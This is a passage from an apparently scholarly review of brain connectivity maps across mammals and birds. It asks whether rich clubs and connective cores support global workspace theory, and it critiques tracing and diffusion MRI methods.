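The most serious objection to the collated maps is that a zero can mean either that researchers tested for a connection and found none, or that nobody tested for it. Harriger and colleagues did not distinguish between the two, and the rat study also scored unreported connections as absent.

The rat database shows how much unreported connections can affect estimates of density. Its 71 regions, four of which the network analysis dropped, allow 4,970 directed connections. Researchers had reported 1,424 of these as present and 1,955 as absent, leaving 1,591, almost a third, unreported. The density is 29% if the unreported connections are counted as absent and 42% if they are excluded.

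Missing tests can create false hubs as well as lower the density. A region will accumulate known connections if many laboratories study it and look peripheral if few do. The choice of tracer could also distort the balance of input and output, since a region injected mainly with retrograde tracers will appear to receive more than it sends. The collecting and emitting regions in the macaque's rich club may partly reflect this choice. The macaque map also contains duplicates, because anatomists divide the cortex differently. Area 10, for example, appears both as a whole and as four separate parts.

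Systematic tracing avoids these problems by using one method and one set of boundaries. In *Cortical High-Density Counterstream Architectures*, Markov, Ercsey-Ravasz and colleagues (2013) divided the macaque cortex into 91 areas and reviewed the results of retrograde tracer injections in 29 of them. According to *Connection strength of the macaque connectome augments topological and functional network attributes*, the injections covered every lobe and revealed 1,615 pathways. On average, an injected area therefore receives input from about 56 of the 90 other areas.

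The experiments tested every possible connection among the 29 injected areas, in both directions. Of these 812 connections, 536 exist, a density of 66%. Markov and colleagues report that earlier macaque maps that counted untested connections as absent had densities of 5% to 25%. In 1991 Daniel Felleman and David Van Essen instead marked untested connections in the visual system as unknown, and predicted that testing them would bring the density to 45%. Many of the newly found connections are sparse and link distant areas, which is why less sensitive methods had missed them.

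Other systematic maps are dense too. *Network topology of the marmoset connectome* reports a density of 63% for 55 areas of the marmoset, a small monkey. The data come from 143 retrograde tracer injections in 52 animals, according to *Structural Attributes and Principles of the Neocortical Connectome in the Marmoset Monkey*. In the mouse, Răzvan Gămănuţ and colleagues (2018) injected 19 of 47 cortical areas and found a density of 97%, with about ten of the 342 possible connections between the injected areas missing.

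| Map | Method | Regions | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaque cortex | Collated studies | 242 | 7% |
| Cat cortex | Collated studies | 53 | 30% |
| Rat, cortex and deep structures | Collated studies | 67 | 32% |
| Marmoset cortex | Systematic injections | 55 | 63% |
| Macaque cortex | Systematic injections | 29 | 66% |
| Mouse cortex | Systematic injections | 19 | 97% |

These densities are not strictly comparable, because they also depend on how finely anatomists divide the brain. Treating two neighbouring areas as one pools their connections. But the gap between 7% and 66% for the same species is too large for boundaries alone to explain, and it changes what can count as a hub.

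In the collated macaque map, the average region has about 34 incoming and outgoing connections in total, while the best-connected region has more than 120. In the 29-area map, the average is 37 and the maximum possible is 56, only one and a half times as many. In the mouse, the maximum possible is only 3% above the average, so no region of the cortex stands out as a hub if we record only whether each connection exists.

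High density also weakens the usual rich-club tests, because when most possible connections exist, there are few ways to rearrange them without changing how many each region has. Harriger and colleagues warn that randomisation can become difficult or impossible in dense networks.

Markov and colleagues calculate that the macaque's density would fall to 53%, still far above the old estimates, if the weakest connections (those with fewer than ten labelled neurons per injection) were discarded as noise. They also point out that earlier publications had already reported 37% of these weak connections.

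### Weights, the bow tie and the cost of distance

The reply to the density objection is that connections differ enormously in strength. In the macaque, one connection can be about 100,000 times as strong as another. Two areas that receive connections from the same 20 sources can therefore have very different input profiles. *A macaque connectome for large-scale network simulations in TheVirtualBrain* describes the strengths in a matrix drawn from the collated database as only weak, moderate or strong, so the older data could not show the full range of strengths.

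Markov and colleagues also found a core in the unweighted network. They identified 13 cliques of ten areas each, a clique being a group in which every possible connection exists. Together these cliques form a core of 17 areas. Within the core, 92% of possible connections exist, compared with 49% among the other 12 areas and 54% between those areas and the core.

All seven injected prefrontal areas belong to the core, along with parietal, temporal, premotor and cingulate areas. The primary visual and motor areas are outside it. This is close to what Dehaene and Changeux's theory predicts. It also partly agrees with the collated map, but parietal area 7b is in Harriger's 12-member club and outside Markov's core.

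Connections also differ in the cortical layers where they start and end. Feedforward connections, which carry signals away from the senses, start mainly in the upper layers and end in layer four of their target. Feedback connections start mainly in the deep layers and end outside layer four. Markov and colleagues sorted the areas outside the core by their feedforward and feedback connections with it, and drew the result as a bow tie with the core as its knot.

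Areas in the left wing, including most of the visual areas, send mainly feedforward connections into the core and receive mainly feedback from it. Areas in the right wing show the reverse pattern, and Markov and colleagues suggest that they may monitor or coordinate the core. Both wings have connections with the core in both directions, so the bow tie is not a one-way route from input to output, and the left wing and core form the loop that ignition would require.

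Markov and colleagues then offer an explanation of the core that has nothing to do with broadcasting. The number of axons in the macaque cortex falls exponentially with their length,

*p*(*d*) = *c*e^(−*λd*),

where *d* is the distance in millimetres and *λ* is 0.188, which means that the number halves about every 3.7 millimetres. Random networks built with this rule alone had nearly the same number of cliques of each size as the real cortex. When length cost nothing, the random networks had no cliques of eight or more areas. The core may thus be a by-product of the price of long axons and the positions of the areas.

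The connection weights fit the workspace hypothesis awkwardly. Markov and colleagues removed connections from the macaque network, weakest first, and calculated how easily signals could still cross it. The result hardly changed until 76% of the connections were gone. The strong connections that remained averaged 16 millimetres in length, compared with 27 millimetres for those removed, and they grouped the areas into local functional regions. A broadcast has to reach beyond these regions, so it depends largely on the weaker, longer connections.

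Connections between the core and the other areas are also weaker on average than those within either group. The rat shows a similar pattern on a coarser scale. Connections between its hubs are the strongest, while those from hubs to other regions, which would carry a broadcast, are on average the weakest. The differences in the rat are modest, and weak connections may still be effective because local cortical circuits can amplify faint signals from distant areas. Markov, Ercsey-Ravasz and colleagues found in *The role of long-range connections* (2013) that long-distance connections are especially prevalent for prefrontal areas, and suggested that they serve large-scale communication.

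### The four conditions in mammals

The rat study and the 29-area macaque map contain enough detail to apply the four structural conditions directly. The percentages in the first four rows of the table are shares of the possible connections of each kind, calculated from the published totals.

| Connections | Rat | Macaque |
|---|---|---|
| From other regions into the core | about 45% | 58% |
| From the core to other regions | about 51% | 50% |
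| Within the core | about 84% | 92% |
| Among the other regions | about 19% | 49% |
| Share of the core's internal connections that are two-way | 94% | at least 90% |
| Size of the core | 14 of 67 | 17 of 29 |

The hubs in these brains have both wide input and wide output. In the macaque, even the primary visual cortex, the least connected of the areas outside the core, sends connections to four core areas and receives them from four. The rat's hubs lie in five of its six modules. They include secondary motor cortex, an olfactory area, the entorhinal cortex (which serves memory) and part of the amygdala (which helps assign value), so they span all the major categories that Zacks and Jablonka list.

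But the rat and macaque differ in how much the rest of the brain would need the core. In the rat, connections between a hub and another region are more than twice as common as connections between two regions outside the core. In the macaque, the two kinds are almost equally common (54% and 49%), so two specialist areas can often communicate directly, without going through the core. The macaque cortex therefore fits poorly with Shanahan's picture of a core that reduces the need for direct connections.

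Both animals most clearly meet the condition of having two-way links within the core. The evidence is weaker for the cat and the collated macaque map because it is mainly a high density of connections among the hubs, which may partly reflect how often anatomists have studied them.

Small size is the hardest condition to judge. The macaque's 12-member rich club is 5% of the cortex, but the innermost *k*-core of the same map contains 104 regions, or 43%. In the systematic map, the core contains 17 of the 29 injected areas, or 59%, but this overstates its share of the whole cortex because the 29 were selected from 91. Markov and colleagues argue that the full network must have a dense core containing these 17 areas and perhaps others, which would make it at least 19% of the 91. A core of that size could still funnel signals in and out, while one covering half the cortex would look more like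 the extended cortical workspace that Baars and colleagues describe.

The mouse fails this condition if we count connections without their weights, because the core then includes nearly the whole network. With weights, a smaller core might emerge, but its size would depend on the minimum strength for counting a connection, which the theory doesn't specify. Any future analysis of the macaque will face the same difficulty. How small the macaque's core is also depends on the 62 areas missing from the 29-area matrix, which is still used, for example in *A general framework for characterizing optimal communication in brain networks* (2025).

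## The human brain mapped with MRI

Researchers cannot use tract tracing on living people, so they map the human connectome with diffusion MRI, which measures the movement of water in the brain. A scan covers the whole brain in under an hour, but the map does not show which direction connections run, and it includes some connections that do not exist.

### From water to fibres

Water molecules in brain tissue move at random. Inside a bundle of axons, membranes restrict this movement, so the water spreads further along the bundle than across it. The scanner measures this spread in many directions within each voxel, a block of tissue two or three millimetres wide. Researchers take the direction of greatest spread to be the direction of the axons.

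A computer program then joins these local directions into long curves, a step called tractography. Hagmann, Cammoun and colleagues (2008), in *Mapping the Structural Core of Human Cerebral Cortex*, used about three million starting points in the white matter, the tissue that contains the brain's long axons. The program extended a curve in both directions from each point, one millimetre at a time. It followed the local direction closest to the curve's current course, and stopped if the curve had to bend too sharply. Between half and two-thirds of the curves connected two places in the cortex. Two regions had an edge if at least one curve ran between them, and the edge's weight depended on the number of curves.

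Researchers call these curves fibres or streamlines, but each is only an estimate of where a bundle of axons runs. Where two bundles cross inside a voxel, the program may continue along the wrong one, and so miss a real connection or create a false one. As a check, Hagmann and colleagues scanned a macaque brain and compared the result with tracer studies. In the scan, 78.9% of the fibres ran between areas known to be connected, and 6.1% ran between areas where tracer studies had reported no connection. For the other 15%, nobody knew whether a connection existed. These are percentages of fibres, so a few thick bundles may account for much of the agreement. They also don't show how many real connections the scan missed.

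### What the missing arrows hide

Diffusion MRI tracks the movement of water along axons. Water moves equally well in both directions, but nerve impulses almost always travel in only one, so the method can show that two regions are connected but not which one sends the signals. As in the twelve-node example, a hub that only collects signals looks the same as one that broadcasts them. The method also can't show whether the links within a core run both ways.

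Kale, Zalesky and Gollo (2018), in *Estimating the impact of structural directionality*, tested how much missing information about direction matters, using six animal maps: three of the macaque and one each of the cat, mouse and roundworm. They deleted the one-way connections, made them two-way, or did some of each. They then compared the important nodes before and after, dividing the number identified both times by the number identified at least once. This overlap was 86.7% for a broad core containing roughly half the network, 79% for hubs and 68.2% for the most connected hubs. A map without directions is therefore more reliable for identifying a broad central zone than for picking out the few regions that would form a small core.

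The original directed connections also show that hubs can have unequal numbers of inputs and outputs. In the cat, 66% of rich-club regions have more inputs than outputs, while in the mouse map that Kale and colleagues used, every hub has far more outputs than inputs. The mouse result may partly reflect the method, since all the mouse data came from anterograde tracers, which reveal only outputs.

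One way to add the missing directions to a human map is to take them from another species. *Predictive Model of Spread of Progressive Supranuclear Palsy Using Directional Network Diffusion* does this with directions from the mouse. In the combined map, most connections between cortical areas run both ways, and the strongly one-way connections mainly involve structures below the cortex. The cores of the rat and macaque also have mostly two-way links. We can therefore reasonably assume that a core in the human cortex both sends and receives signals, but this assumption rests on data from other animals and is weaker for deeper structures.

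### A posterior core and a rich club

Hagmann and colleagues scanned five men aged 24 to 32. They divided the cortex into 66 regions, and these into 998 parcels of about 1.5 square centimetres each. They then ranked the regions on six measures, including degree, betweenness and membership of the innermost *k*-core. Eight regions in each hemisphere stood out:

- the precuneus, the posterior cingulate cortex and the isthmus of the cingulate, on the inner surface towards the back of the brain;
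- the cuneus, a visual region, and the paracentral lobule, which serves movement and touch;
- the superior and inferior parietal cortex;
- the banks of the superior temporal sulcus, a groove along the side of the brain.

This posterior core makes up 16 of the 66 regions, or 24%. Hagmann and colleagues do not report what share of shortest paths passes through it. The closest figure they give is that over 70% of the connection weight between modules is attached to the two modules that contain most of the core. But those modules also contain regions outside the core, such as the cortex around the calcarine sulcus, where the primary visual area lies.

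In *Modeling the Impact of Lesions in the Human Brain*, Alstott, Breakspear and colleagues (2009) simulated damage to the same network. When they repeatedly deleted the parcel with the highest betweenness, the network broke apart after 164 deletions. When they chose parcels by degree, it held together until they had deleted about three-quarters of the parcels. Randomised networks with the same degrees stayed connected through more than 700 deletions by betweenness, so the real network depends unusually heavily on a few central parcels.

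Alstott and colleagues also simulated brain activity and removed blocks of 50 neighbouring parcels, each about 5% of the cortex. They counted the pairs of remaining parcels whose activity became significantly more or less correlated. In the right hemisphere, removing a block centred on the precuneus changed 8,694 pairs, compared with 1,621 for a visual block and 1,851 for a motor block. But removing a block in the anterior cingulate cortex changed 26,384 pairs and removing one in the superior frontal cortex changed 21,448, although neither region belongs to the posterior core. Removing a block centred on the inferior parietal cortex, which does belong to the core, changed only 2,636.

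Van den Heuvel and Sporns (2011), in *Rich-Club Organization of the Human Connectome*, scanned 15 men and 6 women. Their map has 82 regions, 14 of them below the cortex. The rich club they describe has 12 members, six in each hemisphere: the precuneus, the superior parietal cortex, the superior frontal cortex, the hippocampus, the thalamus and the putamen, a deep structure involved in movement. Each member has more than 17 connections, while the average region has 12.

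At least one member of the rich club lies on 89% of the shortest paths between regions outside the club, compared with 32% for random sets of 12 regions, but any 12 well-connected regions would probably lie on more of these paths than a random set. A stricter comparison, with random networks that had the same degrees, showed only a small excess in the macaque. The review *Rich-club in the brain's macrostructure* gives a lower figure for humans, about 69% of all paths.

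The simulated damage is better evidence that the links between hubs matter. Van den Heuvel and Sporns deleted every connection within the club, which reduced the network's global efficiency by 18%. Global efficiency is the average, over all pairs of regions, of one divided by the distance between them. Deleting the same total weight of other connections reduced it by at most about 5%, even when all the deleted connections were attached to hubs. The loss therefore comes from cutting links between hubs, not just from weakening the hubs.

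The rich club meets the structural conditions that can be tested on an undirected map. Almost every region is directly linked to at least one member, and the members have more links with each other than they would in random networks with the same degrees (*p* = 0.028, or *p* < 0.001 when connections are weighted). The club is also fairly small, containing 15% of the regions.

### Where the two cores disagree

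The posterior core and the rich club share only the precuneus and the superior parietal cortex. The last column of the table shows where Dehaene and Changeux's theory predicts many workspace neurons.

| Region | Posterior core | Rich club | Expected by the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precuneus | yes | yes | yes |
| Superior parietal cortex | yes | yes | yes |
| Inferior parietal cortex | yes | no | yes |
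| Posterior cingulate cortex and isthmus | yes | no | yes |
| Banks of the superior temporal sulcus | yes | no | yes |
| Cuneus and paracentral lobule | yes | no | no |
| Superior frontal cortex | no | yes | yes |
| Lateral prefrontal cortex | no | no | yes |
| Thalamus, hippocampus and putamen | not mapped | yes | no |

Both cores include the parietal half of the prefrontal-parietal workspace but lack most of the prefrontal half. The posterior core has no prefrontal member, and the rich club has only the superior frontal cortex. The lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobe, is in neither. The macaque's core, by contrast, includes many prefrontal areas.

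However, the prefrontal cortex isn't cut off in the human maps. Hagmann and colleagues found parcels with high betweenness in the superior and middle frontal gyri, and simulated frontal damage had some of the widest effects in the study by Alstott and colleagues. The disagreement is about which regions rank highest, and that depends on the measure.

### Below the cortex

Half of the rich club's members already lie below the cortex, and other maps include more deep structures. Salhi, Kora and colleagues (2022) mapped the brains of 100 young adults twice in *Network analysis of the human structural connectome including the brainstem*. One map used the 84 regions of a popular atlas, and the other added 20 structures, including the brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord.

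In the larger map, the brainstem ranked first by a wide margin in total connection strength, in betweenness and in eigenvector centrality, which counts links to well-connected regions more heavily. The superior frontal cortex and the thalamus also ranked near the top. Because large structures have more fibres, Salhi and colleagues repeated the analysis after dividing each connection's weight by the combined volume of the two regions it joins. The brainstem still ranked high, but the cerebellum, which had seemed well connected, no longer ranked near the top.

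The brainstem may rank high largely because it is treated as a single node. It contains many separate nuclei and bundles of axons that pass through it, so the combined node has connections that no single nucleus has.

Schulte, Senden and colleagues (2025), in *The global communication pathways of the human brain*, avoided this problem by dividing the deep structures too. Their map of 32 people's brains has 718 regions: 360 in the cortex, 233 in the subcortex (which here includes the brainstem) and 125 in the cerebellum. Of the 100 regions with the most connections, 60 are subcortical, 40 are cortical and none are in the cerebellum. About one in four subcortical regions is in this group, compared with one in nine cortical regions. Each of the nine subcortical structures contains at least one of these 100 regions, so no structure, including the thalamus, is the sole centre.

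When the deep structures are included, the most central nodes are no longer mainly cortical. The 100 hubs have 93% of the possible connections among themselves, but much of this is expected because each hub has more than 256 connections. By the simple estimate *k*ᵢ*k*ⱼ/2*m*, any two hubs would have at least a 64% chance of being connected.

Schulte and colleagues also modelled how activity would spread through the network. Removing the 30 leading subcortical hubs reduced the influence of the cortex, subcortex and cerebellum on each other by 50%, compared with 24% for the 30 leading cortical hubs. This comparison favours the subcortex, because the cortex and cerebellum have no direct connections to each other and can only interact through the subcortex.

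They describe the subcortical hubs as a bottleneck where signals converge and are then broadcast across the brain. That is close to the definition of a global workspace, but MRI doesn't show which way connections run, so it can't show that the same hubs both collect and broadcast signals. This is least certain below the cortex, where one-way connections seem to be most common.

A subcortical core conflicts with versions of the theory in which the workspace is made of cortical pyramidal cells. Baars and colleagues' version includes the thalamus, so it can accommodate part of such a core. Shanahan places the connective core in the telencephalon, so his version can accommodate the hippocampus and the putamen but not the thalamus or the brainstem.

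### How far the hubs depend on the method

False fibres are common enough that researchers have to remove some by hand. Schulte and colleagues deleted about 13% of the connections before their analysis, mostly direct links between the cortex and the cerebellum, because they contradicted known anatomy. Such filtering can only remove false fibres where the anatomy is already known.

Researchers using tractography have to choose between missing real connections and including false ones. Deterministic tractography follows the single best direction at each step and may miss real long-range connections. Probabilistic tractography samples from several plausible directions, so it finds more of the real connections but also more false ones.

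In *Can hubs of the human connectome be identified consistently with diffusion MRI?*, Gajwani, Oldham and colleagues (2023) tested how much such choices matter. They processed scans of 294 young adults in 1,760 ways, combining ten tractography procedures, four atlases of the cortex and 44 methods of merging individual maps into a group map. They then calculated every region's degree and strength in each group map.

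The location of the hubs varied considerably with the mapping method. In an atlas of 200 regions, deterministic tractography put the most strongly connected regions around the paracentral lobule and the supplementary motor area, while probabilistic tractography put them in the primary visual areas. After correction for region size, the average correlation between the two methods' results was only 0.30. Across 30 versions of the map, the region with the fourth-highest average rank ranged from 1st to 43rd. Only 25% to 39% of the 1,760 maps, depending on the statistic, had connection strength more concentrated in a few regions than an exponential distribution would.

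Region size explains part of the problem. Larger regions have room for more fibres, and the median correlation between a region's strength and its surface area was 0.82. It fell to 0.44 when Gajwani and colleagues counted connections without weighting them.

This casts doubt on the rich club's only prefrontal member. The medial prefrontal cortex was a leading hub only in the 68-region atlas, where it is part of the superior frontal region, the largest in the atlas. In atlases that split the medial prefrontal cortex into smaller pieces, its strength was fairly low. Van den Heuvel and Sporns also divided the cortex into 68 regions.

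Van den Heuvel and Sporns repeated their analysis with 1,170 small cortical parcels and again found a rich club. The superior frontal cortex contributed 1.15 times as many parcels to the rich club as expected from its size in the left hemisphere, and 1.60 times as many in the right. But the superior parietal cortex contributed no more than expected. The most over-represented region was the cortex around the calcarine sulcus, at 3.82 times the expected number. This region contains the primary visual area, so the theory would place it at the periphery.

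Gajwani and colleagues found that correcting for region size changed the ranking of regions only moderately, which they call "somewhat reassuring", and that the method of merging individual maps made little difference. They do not conclude that hubs are an illusion, and they did not test whether hubs form a rich club, although a rich-club analysis starts from the same rankings by degree. They advise processing the same scans in several ways and checking whether a result holds up.

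The three finer atlases agreed better with each other than with the 68-region one. All three had strong regions in the lateral prefrontal cortex, the inferior parietal cortex, the anterior insula and the visual cortex. The first two belong to the prefrontal-parietal workspace, and the lateral prefrontal cortex is the region missing from both earlier cores. The visual cortex, however, is one of the specialized systems that a workspace is supposed to serve.

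## The pigeon forebrain

All mammals inherited their cortex from a common ancestor, so the cores in cats, rats and people may be one inherited core. Birds are a harder test because their last common ancestor with mammals lived about 300 million years ago. Their pallium, the upper part of the forebrain that includes the counterpart of mammalian cortex, also consists mostly of clusters of cells instead of layers. Yet birds are capable of advanced cognition. Crows make tools, and pigeons can discriminate between numbers and draw transitive inferences (if A outranks B and B outranks C, then A outranks C). If such cognition requires a connective core, birds should have one too.

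The difference between the pallium and cortex is smaller than it once seemed. Maldarelli and Güntürkün report that the sensory areas of the pallium have layers and columns much like those of cortex. However, the nidopallium caudolaterale (NCL), the closest functional counterpart of the prefrontal cortex, does not have layers or columns.

In his 2012 paper, Shanahan expected the hubs of a pigeon core to include the NCL, which serves working memory and goal-directed action, and the hippocampal formation, which serves long-term memory. Finding both would support the hypothesis that intelligence evolved independently in apes and birds. Shanahan was already working on the pigeon map and listed the pigeon among the species whose networks had been analysed, so his prediction was not blind.

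### From tracer studies to a network

Shanahan published the map in 2013 with Verner Bingman, Toru Shimizu, Martin Wild and Onur Güntürkün, all of whom had traced pigeon pathways themselves. They drew on 34 tracing studies published between 1970 and 2012, and divided one hemisphere of the telencephalon, the front part of the brain, into 52 regions. For each ordered pair of regions, they entered a 1 if a study had shown a connection and a 0 if none had. The resulting network has 344 directed connections.

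Shanahan and colleagues then looked for modules. Their search program always found the same two large modules, with a modularity of 0.28. They adjusted the division by hand to get five modules, which raised the modularity to 0.30 and made more anatomical sense. They acknowledge that a network usually has several good divisions, which leaves room for subjective choice.

The largest module, the associative module, contains prefrontal-like and premotor regions. The second, the cortico-hippocampal module, contains the hippocampal formation and the olfactory structures. The other three are visual, auditory and viscero-limbic, the last of which includes parts of the amygdala. All except the auditory module resemble modules in the human brain, although the pigeon's are more scattered across the forebrain.

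The five regions with the highest betweenness are also the only five that rank in the top ten for both in-degree and out-degree, so Shanahan and colleagues classify them as hubs. The in-degrees and out-degrees below are counted from the published list of connections.

| Hub | Function | In-degree | Out-degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI (arcopallium intermedium) | Premotor; also receives signals from several senses | 21 | 21 |
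| NCL (nidopallium caudolaterale) | Working memory and control of action | 18 | 19 |
| AD (arcopallium dorsale) | Premotor; also receives signals from several senses | 16 | 15 |
| CDL (area corticoidea dorsolateralis) | Gateway between sensory and limbic areas and the hippocampus | 13 | 15 |
| APH (area parahippocampalis) | Part of the hippocampal formation, which serves spatial memory | 15 | 12 |

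Ranking inputs and outputs separately excludes regions that could only collect information or only broadcast it. The PoA, part of the amygdala, sends connections to 17 regions, more than any hub except AI and NCL, but receives them from only seven. The lateral striatum has the opposite imbalance, with 15 inputs and two outputs.

Shanahan and colleagues also call the five regions connector hubs, because each has a participation coefficient above the conventional threshold of 0.30. This label adds little, because most of the 52 regions exceed that threshold. APH, for example, scores 0.40 but ranks only 29th.

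### Three versions of the core

The other measures select different but overlapping sets of regions. The innermost *k*-core contains about half the network. Its last two sub-shells, the 11 regions that remain longest as the algorithm removes nodes, include all five hubs. The rich club contains only AD, AI and NCL. The knotty centre, the set that best combines internal density with a large share of the betweenness, contains those three and MD (the dorsal mesopallium), but not APH or CDL.

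Shanahan and colleagues explain that APH and CDL have too few connections with the other three hubs to join the rich club. They do not give the number of arcs within each group, but readers can count them from the paper's list of connections.

| | Rich club | Knotty centre | Five hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | AD, AI, NCL | AD, AI, NCL, MD | AD, AI, NCL, APH, CDL |
| Arcs among members | 6 of 6 | 12 of 12 | 10 of 20 |
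| Other regions with an arc into the group | 27 of 49 | 29 of 48 | 34 of 47 |
| Other regions with an arc from the group | 29 of 49 | 31 of 48 | 37 of 47 |

AD, AI and NCL are all connected to each other in both directions, which accounts for six of the ten arcs among the five hubs. The other four connect APH in both directions with AI and CDL. Within this group, a signal from CDL to NCL therefore has to pass through APH and then AI. Removing AI would separate AD and NCL, which handle action and control, from APH and CDL, which are closely tied to the hippocampus.

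The connections between AI and APH also have the least evidence. In their source notes, Shanahan and colleagues cite only a single tracing study from 1986 for both directions.

A shorter route runs through MD, which is outside the group. MD has two-way connections with CDL and with all three members of the rich club, so a signal can get from CDL to NCL in two steps. The two sets of hubs are therefore linked through MD, but the five hubs alone do not form one tightly linked group. A workspace needs its members to reach a common state, and AD, AI, NCL and MD are much better connected for that.

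No member of the rich club or the knotty centre has a direct connection, in either direction, with either of the two hippocampal nuclei in the map. These nuclei connect to the other hubs mainly through APH and CDL. The choice is therefore between a fully interlinked core with limited access to the hippocampus and a broader one missing half its internal links.

The pigeon's rich club also lies entirely within the associative module, whereas the macaque's 12-member club has a member in every module. This difference is less of a problem because the pigeon club's three regions have connections to and from all four of the other modules. Researchers who rank nodes by degree alone can mistake a dense but isolated module for a core, but these regions are not isolated.

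The number of arcs is also weaker evidence once we allow for degree. In a directed network, a simple estimate of the chance of an arc is the sender's out-degree times the receiver's in-degree, divided by the total number of arcs. This estimate is at least 78% for each of the six arcs in the rich club. It tends to be too high for well-connected regions, but even if the true chance were 70% and the arcs were independent, all six would appear in about 12% of random networks. Three regions are too few for strong statistical evidence of a rich club.

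For the five hubs, the same estimate predicts about 15 arcs, but only ten exist. Shanahan and colleagues' comparison with 200 random networks is consistent with this. CDL and APH have the fourth and fifth highest total degrees, so they would be the next to join the rich club, but it has only three members. The five hubs have many connections to the rest of the forebrain, but there is no sign that they have more with each other than expected from their degrees.

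The pigeon clearly meets three of the four structural conditions. The hubs have wide input and wide output, and they make up only 10% of the regions. About 31% of the possible arcs between hubs and other regions exist in each direction, compared with 9% among the other regions. This makes the pigeon more like the rat than the macaque, whose specialist areas often connect directly. The remaining condition, dense two-way links within the core, holds for the rich club and the knotty centre but only partly for the five hubs, although the ten arcs among the hubs all form two-way pairs.

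In chains like CDL–APH–AI, two regions connect only through a third. Shanahan and colleagues found that such chains are far more common in the pigeon than in random networks with the same degrees, and the same is true of the cat and macaque. They suggest that these chains balance integration with segregation, since the middle region links two others that remain partly independent. This arrangement may be useful, but it differs from a core whose members all influence each other directly.

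### The random baselines

Shanahan and colleagues also conclude that the pigeon forebrain is a small-world network, with dense local clusters and short paths. They measure clustering by how often two neighbours of a region are connected to each other (the clustering coefficient). The small-world index is the network's clustering divided by its average path length, with both taken relative to the same random baseline. A value well above 1 indicates a small world.

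The first baseline, which is meant to keep only the number of regions and arcs, appears to contain a mistake. The pigeon network has 344 of the 2,652 (52 × 51) possible arcs, a density of 0.13. In a random network, two neighbours of a region are no more likely to be connected than any other two regions, so the baseline clustering coefficient should also be about 0.13, but the reported value is 0.26.

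The likely explanation is that the random networks had about twice as many arcs as the real one. Shanahan and colleagues state that their baseline agrees with the formula *k*/*n*, where *k* is the average degree and *n* the number of regions. If *k* counts incoming and outgoing arcs together, it is 688/52, or 13.2, and the formula gives 0.25. Counting only one direction gives 0.13. The baseline's average path length of 1.76 steps also fits a network with twice the arcs, since with 344 arcs it should be about 2.25.

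If this is a mistake, it weakened their case, because it produced a small-world index of 1.04, which they call insignificant. A baseline with the right density would give about 2.6.

The comparison with the second baseline is better evidence, because these random networks keep every region's in-degree and out-degree and so have the right number of arcs. The pigeon's clustering coefficient is 0.3647, compared with 0.2514 in the random networks, while its paths are only slightly longer (2.40 steps against 2.31). The resulting small-world index of 1.40 falls between those of the cat (1.30) and the macaque (1.71). This supports the small-world claim, but small-world structure is weak evidence for a workspace because a network can have it without having a connective core, as Shanahan's own model of coupled oscillators showed.

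### What the map leaves out

The pigeon map covers only the telencephalon, so it omits the thalamus and brainstem, which contain some of the best-connected regions in the human maps. It also gives a pathway of a few axons the same weight as a major bundle, so we cannot tell whether the hubs' links to the rest of the forebrain are weak, as they are in the rat.

A 0 in the map means only that no study had reported a connection. Shanahan and colleagues note that at least one tracer study had targeted each region, and that 49 of the 52 regions had been examined with both anterograde and retrograde tracers. Anatomists therefore had a chance to find every pathway, but they may not have tested every pair with equally sensitive methods. The map's density of 13% is within the range of older macaque maps, made before systematic injections raised the macaque figure to 66%. A similar survey of the pigeon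 might add many weak connections and make the hubs stand out less.

Uneven attention from researchers may also affect which regions are identified as hubs. Of NCL's 37 connections, 35 appear in a single study of that region (Kröner and Güntürkün, 1999). That study is the only evidence for ten of them, including the arc from AD to NCL, one of the six arcs in the rich club. These connections may be real, but a region without such a dedicated study would probably have fewer known connections.

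Shanahan and colleagues write that the five hubs "might be designated the connective core", that the rich club and knotty centre give this "qualified support", and that the results are "suggestive of the possibility" that the same regions are central to bird cognition. They make no claim about consciousness.

Maldarelli and Güntürkün go further, describing the same five hubs as "densely interconnected to each other" and as a potential substrate for a global workspace. They conclude that birds largely meet the theory's anatomical requirements. However, "densely interconnected" fits AD, AI and NCL, but not all five hubs.

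### Inherited hubs and convergent hubs

Shanahan's 2012 paper treated a pigeon core containing NCL and hippocampal hubs as support for convergent evolution. The 2013 results complicated this account. Birds and mammals probably inherited the hippocampal formation from their common ancestor, so APH may be a hub in birds for the same reason that related regions are hubs in mammals. NCL, AD and AI have similar functions to prefrontal and premotor areas in mammals but probably did not descend from the same structures. Their central position may therefore have evolved independently.

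The evidence for convergence comes from the same three regions that make up the rich club. *Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain* describes a further similarity between NCL and the prefrontal cortex. NCL is usually identified as the part of the pallium with the richest supply of dopamine fibres. Some of these fibres form "baskets" around individual neurons, which may allow the precise targeting that the layers of prefrontal cortex provide in mammals.

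If a core evolved separately in birds and mammals, it would be less likely to be an accident of mammalian ancestry, but that would not show that evolution favoured it for broadcasting. Both lineages also had to save space and energy, and both have modules and hubs, which can produce a dense core as a by-product. Shanahan and colleagues propose that similar selective pressures acted on species with advanced cognition. To test that, we would need comparable maps of birds and mammals with less advanced cognition, to see whether their cores are weaker.

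The comparison between species also depends on which mammalian map we use. Shanahan and colleagues cite the superior frontal cortex as one human counterpart of the pigeon's associative hubs, but its high rank depends partly on how researchers divide the human cortex. The macaque is a better comparison, because systematic tracing places all seven injected prefrontal areas in its core.

Both kinds of hub could fit Zacks and Jablonka's proposal that the workspace began in the counterpart of the hippocampus and later separated from memory. The weak link between the pigeon's hippocampal hubs and its rich club is compatible with such a separation, but the proposal would also fit a stronger link. A map of one living species also cannot show what its ancestors' brains were like.

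### Songbirds

A newer map includes the deep structures that the pigeon map lacks. *The songbird connectome (OSCINE-NET.ORG)* (Savoy, Anderson and Gogola, 2024) collates tracing studies of 14 songbird species, although 79% of the entries come from zebra finches. Its network has 187 nodes and 1,107 connections, and extends from the pallium through the thalamus and brainstem to the muscles and sense organs. The purely random baseline has a clustering coefficient of 0.03, which matches the songbird network's density, as expected for a random network.

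Savoy and colleagues found a rich club of four regions: NCL, AI, the front part of the hyperpallium apicale (a visual and somatosensory area), and the paraventricular nucleus of the hypothalamus. Their criterion was lenient, because the density of connections among the best-connected regions had to exceed the average for random networks by only one standard deviation. If the densities of random networks were normally distributed, about one in six would meet this criterion at any given threshold.

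They then added three regions with high degree and betweenness to form a "rich broker club" of seven. The additions are the optic tectum in the midbrain, the medial preoptic nucleus in the hypothalamus and the nucleus uvaeformis in the thalamus. The seven regions make up less than 4% of the network but take part in 29% of its connections and link directly with 71% of its nodes.

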